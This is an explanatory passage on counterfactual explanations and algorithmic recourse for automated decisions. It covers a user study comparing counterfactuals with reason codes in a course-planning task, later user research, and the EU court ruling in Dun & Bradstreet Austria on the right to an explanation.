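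Advice that is accurate about the model can still turn out badly for the applicant. An applicant who changes employers to earn more also resets their length of employment. Changing only the income in the model's input ignores this causal link between features. If the letter never mentioned length of employment, the applicant had no reason to protect it. They may also want the new job for its health insurance, and care more about that than about the loan.

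In some models, increasing a feature helps only up to a point. A model might score applicants with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer could stay too long. A list that gives "length of employment" as a reason doesn't show whether the applicant's time in the job is too short or too long. The decision may also set an interest rate, and a change that is enough to get a loan at a high rate may not be enough for a low one. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the counterfactual that leads to its most profitable rate.

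The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to give advice that suits them, and collecting that information would invade their privacy. Offering several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, would let the applicant choose but could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers have towards clients.

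### Planning courses from each kind of explanation

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested what people do when the system lacks important information about the applicant. Participants recruited online acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants read an explanation, presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course added one star.

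The students were struggling to pay their rent and might have to drop out, so a good plan had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. Participants earned a bonus of $0.05 for a successful two-semester plan, $0.01 for a successful three-semester plan and nothing for a plan that failed. The model that accepted or refused students had no information about the timetable or the rent.

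The first experiment compared a counterfactual, which was the nearest résumé that the model would accept, with reason codes, which listed the three skills with the largest weights in the model, in order of importance. On "aligned" timetables, a student could finish the courses needed for the counterfactual résumé in two semesters. On "misaligned" ones those courses took three, although one of the seven ways to get accepted took only two. The misaligned timetables also made the reason codes harder to follow, because the most important skill was unavailable in the first semester.

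A ranking of the skills by weight can help here. Call the skills A, B, C and D, with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose a student is 2.0 points short. The nearest accepted résumé by straight-line distance adds two stars in A and one in B, for 2.1 points. If the timetable offers A once in the second semester and once in the third, that plan takes three semesters. One course in A, two in B and one in C also add 2.1 points, and can fit into two semesters. A participant who knows that the order is A, B, C can find this second plan, which the counterfactual doesn't show, by taking whatever is available and moving down the list.

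The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a feature attribution, a bar chart that showed the weights without numbers. The third used two counterfactuals side by side. Every participant worked with both kinds of explanation in their experiment and with each type of timetable. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers analysed data from 100 participants in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third. The semester figures in the table are averages for successful plans only.

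| Experiment | Explanation | Plans accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Attribution bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, acceptance rates didn't differ significantly, but speed did. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 with counterfactuals means that only about one in ten took two, compared with about half with reason codes. Most participants given a counterfactual followed it closely even when it was slow, whereas those given reason codes mentioned time more often when they described their choices.

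The bar chart didn't improve on the plain list. It led to slightly slower plans on misaligned timetables, apparently because some participants concentrated on the skill with the longest bar.

Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by 16 percentage points over reason codes. On a third type of timetable, where a student could finish one of the two suggestions in two semesters, the average was 2.13 semesters with two counterfactuals and 2.34 with reason codes. When both suggestions took three semesters, though, nearly everyone took three. Showing several counterfactuals therefore helps with unknown circumstances only if one of them suits the person. It can also ease the conflict between recourse and robustness.

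Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to speed on the misaligned timetables, where reason codes did best in all three experiments. But the speed measure excludes students whose plans failed. In the third experiment, about 28% of plans based on reason codes failed, compared with 12% of those based on two counterfactuals. A student who would find a second refusal worse than an extra semester might reasonably prefer the counterfactuals.

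The researchers built the misaligned timetables so that the counterfactual would be slow, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. The data were artificial, and the participants weren't planning their own lives. The reason codes differed from American principal reasons because they ranked skills by weight rather than by the student's shortfall. A student already strong in A would still see A at the top, which is useful for planning because another star in A is worth the most. A list of shortfalls might put a less valuable skill first.

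In each experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes, even when that alternative was the single counterfactual that led to slower plans. They liked its exact numbers. Choosing an explanation by surveying people's preferences would have given students with misaligned timetables the wrong one.

### Few tests with users

Experiments like these are uncommon. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of about 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users, often with limitations. Researchers had compared only seven of the methods with another method in a user test.

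Later studies, which Upadhyay and colleagues review up to early 2025, give mixed results. In experiments by Greta Warren and colleagues, counterfactuals helped people predict an AI system's decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations. Using the same task, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne found that counterfactuals made people's own decisions more accurate than causal explanations did. Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew found that people assessing patients relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they saw counterfactuals instead of feature scores. But judges making pretrial decisions about defendants first misunderstood counterfactuals and then ignored them.

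None of those people was trying to reverse a decision about themselves. A judge has to decide about the actual defendant, so a description of a different one is of little use, but a refused applicant may want a description of an applicant who would have been accepted. GAM Coach, a tool built for applicants, lets them state which changes they would find difficult. Its users preferred the personalised plans to standard counterfactuals, but the course-planning experiments are a reason not to rely on preferences alone.

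### The European right to an explanation

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, recognised such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good, which didn't match the refusal. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate.

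The regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The main purpose of the explanation is to let the person give their point of view and contest the decision.

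The judgment also covers counterfactuals, but its wording is weaker than a duty to provide them. For profiling like that in the case, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says such information "could in particular be appropriate".

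Counterfactuals therefore fit the European rule better than the American one, though the European rule doesn't require them. One counterfactual would probably not be enough, since the sentence about an income of 40 doesn't show that the bank also used savings. A fuller letter might read: "We used your income and savings. We would have approved you with an income of £40,000 and the same savings, or with savings of £30,000 and the same income." Feature scores alone fit the European rule less well, because they don't necessarily show what would have changed the result.

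In the EU, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake. Barocas and colleagues expected firms to resist offering many counterfactuals for fear of exposing their models. Firms can still raise that concern with the authority or court.
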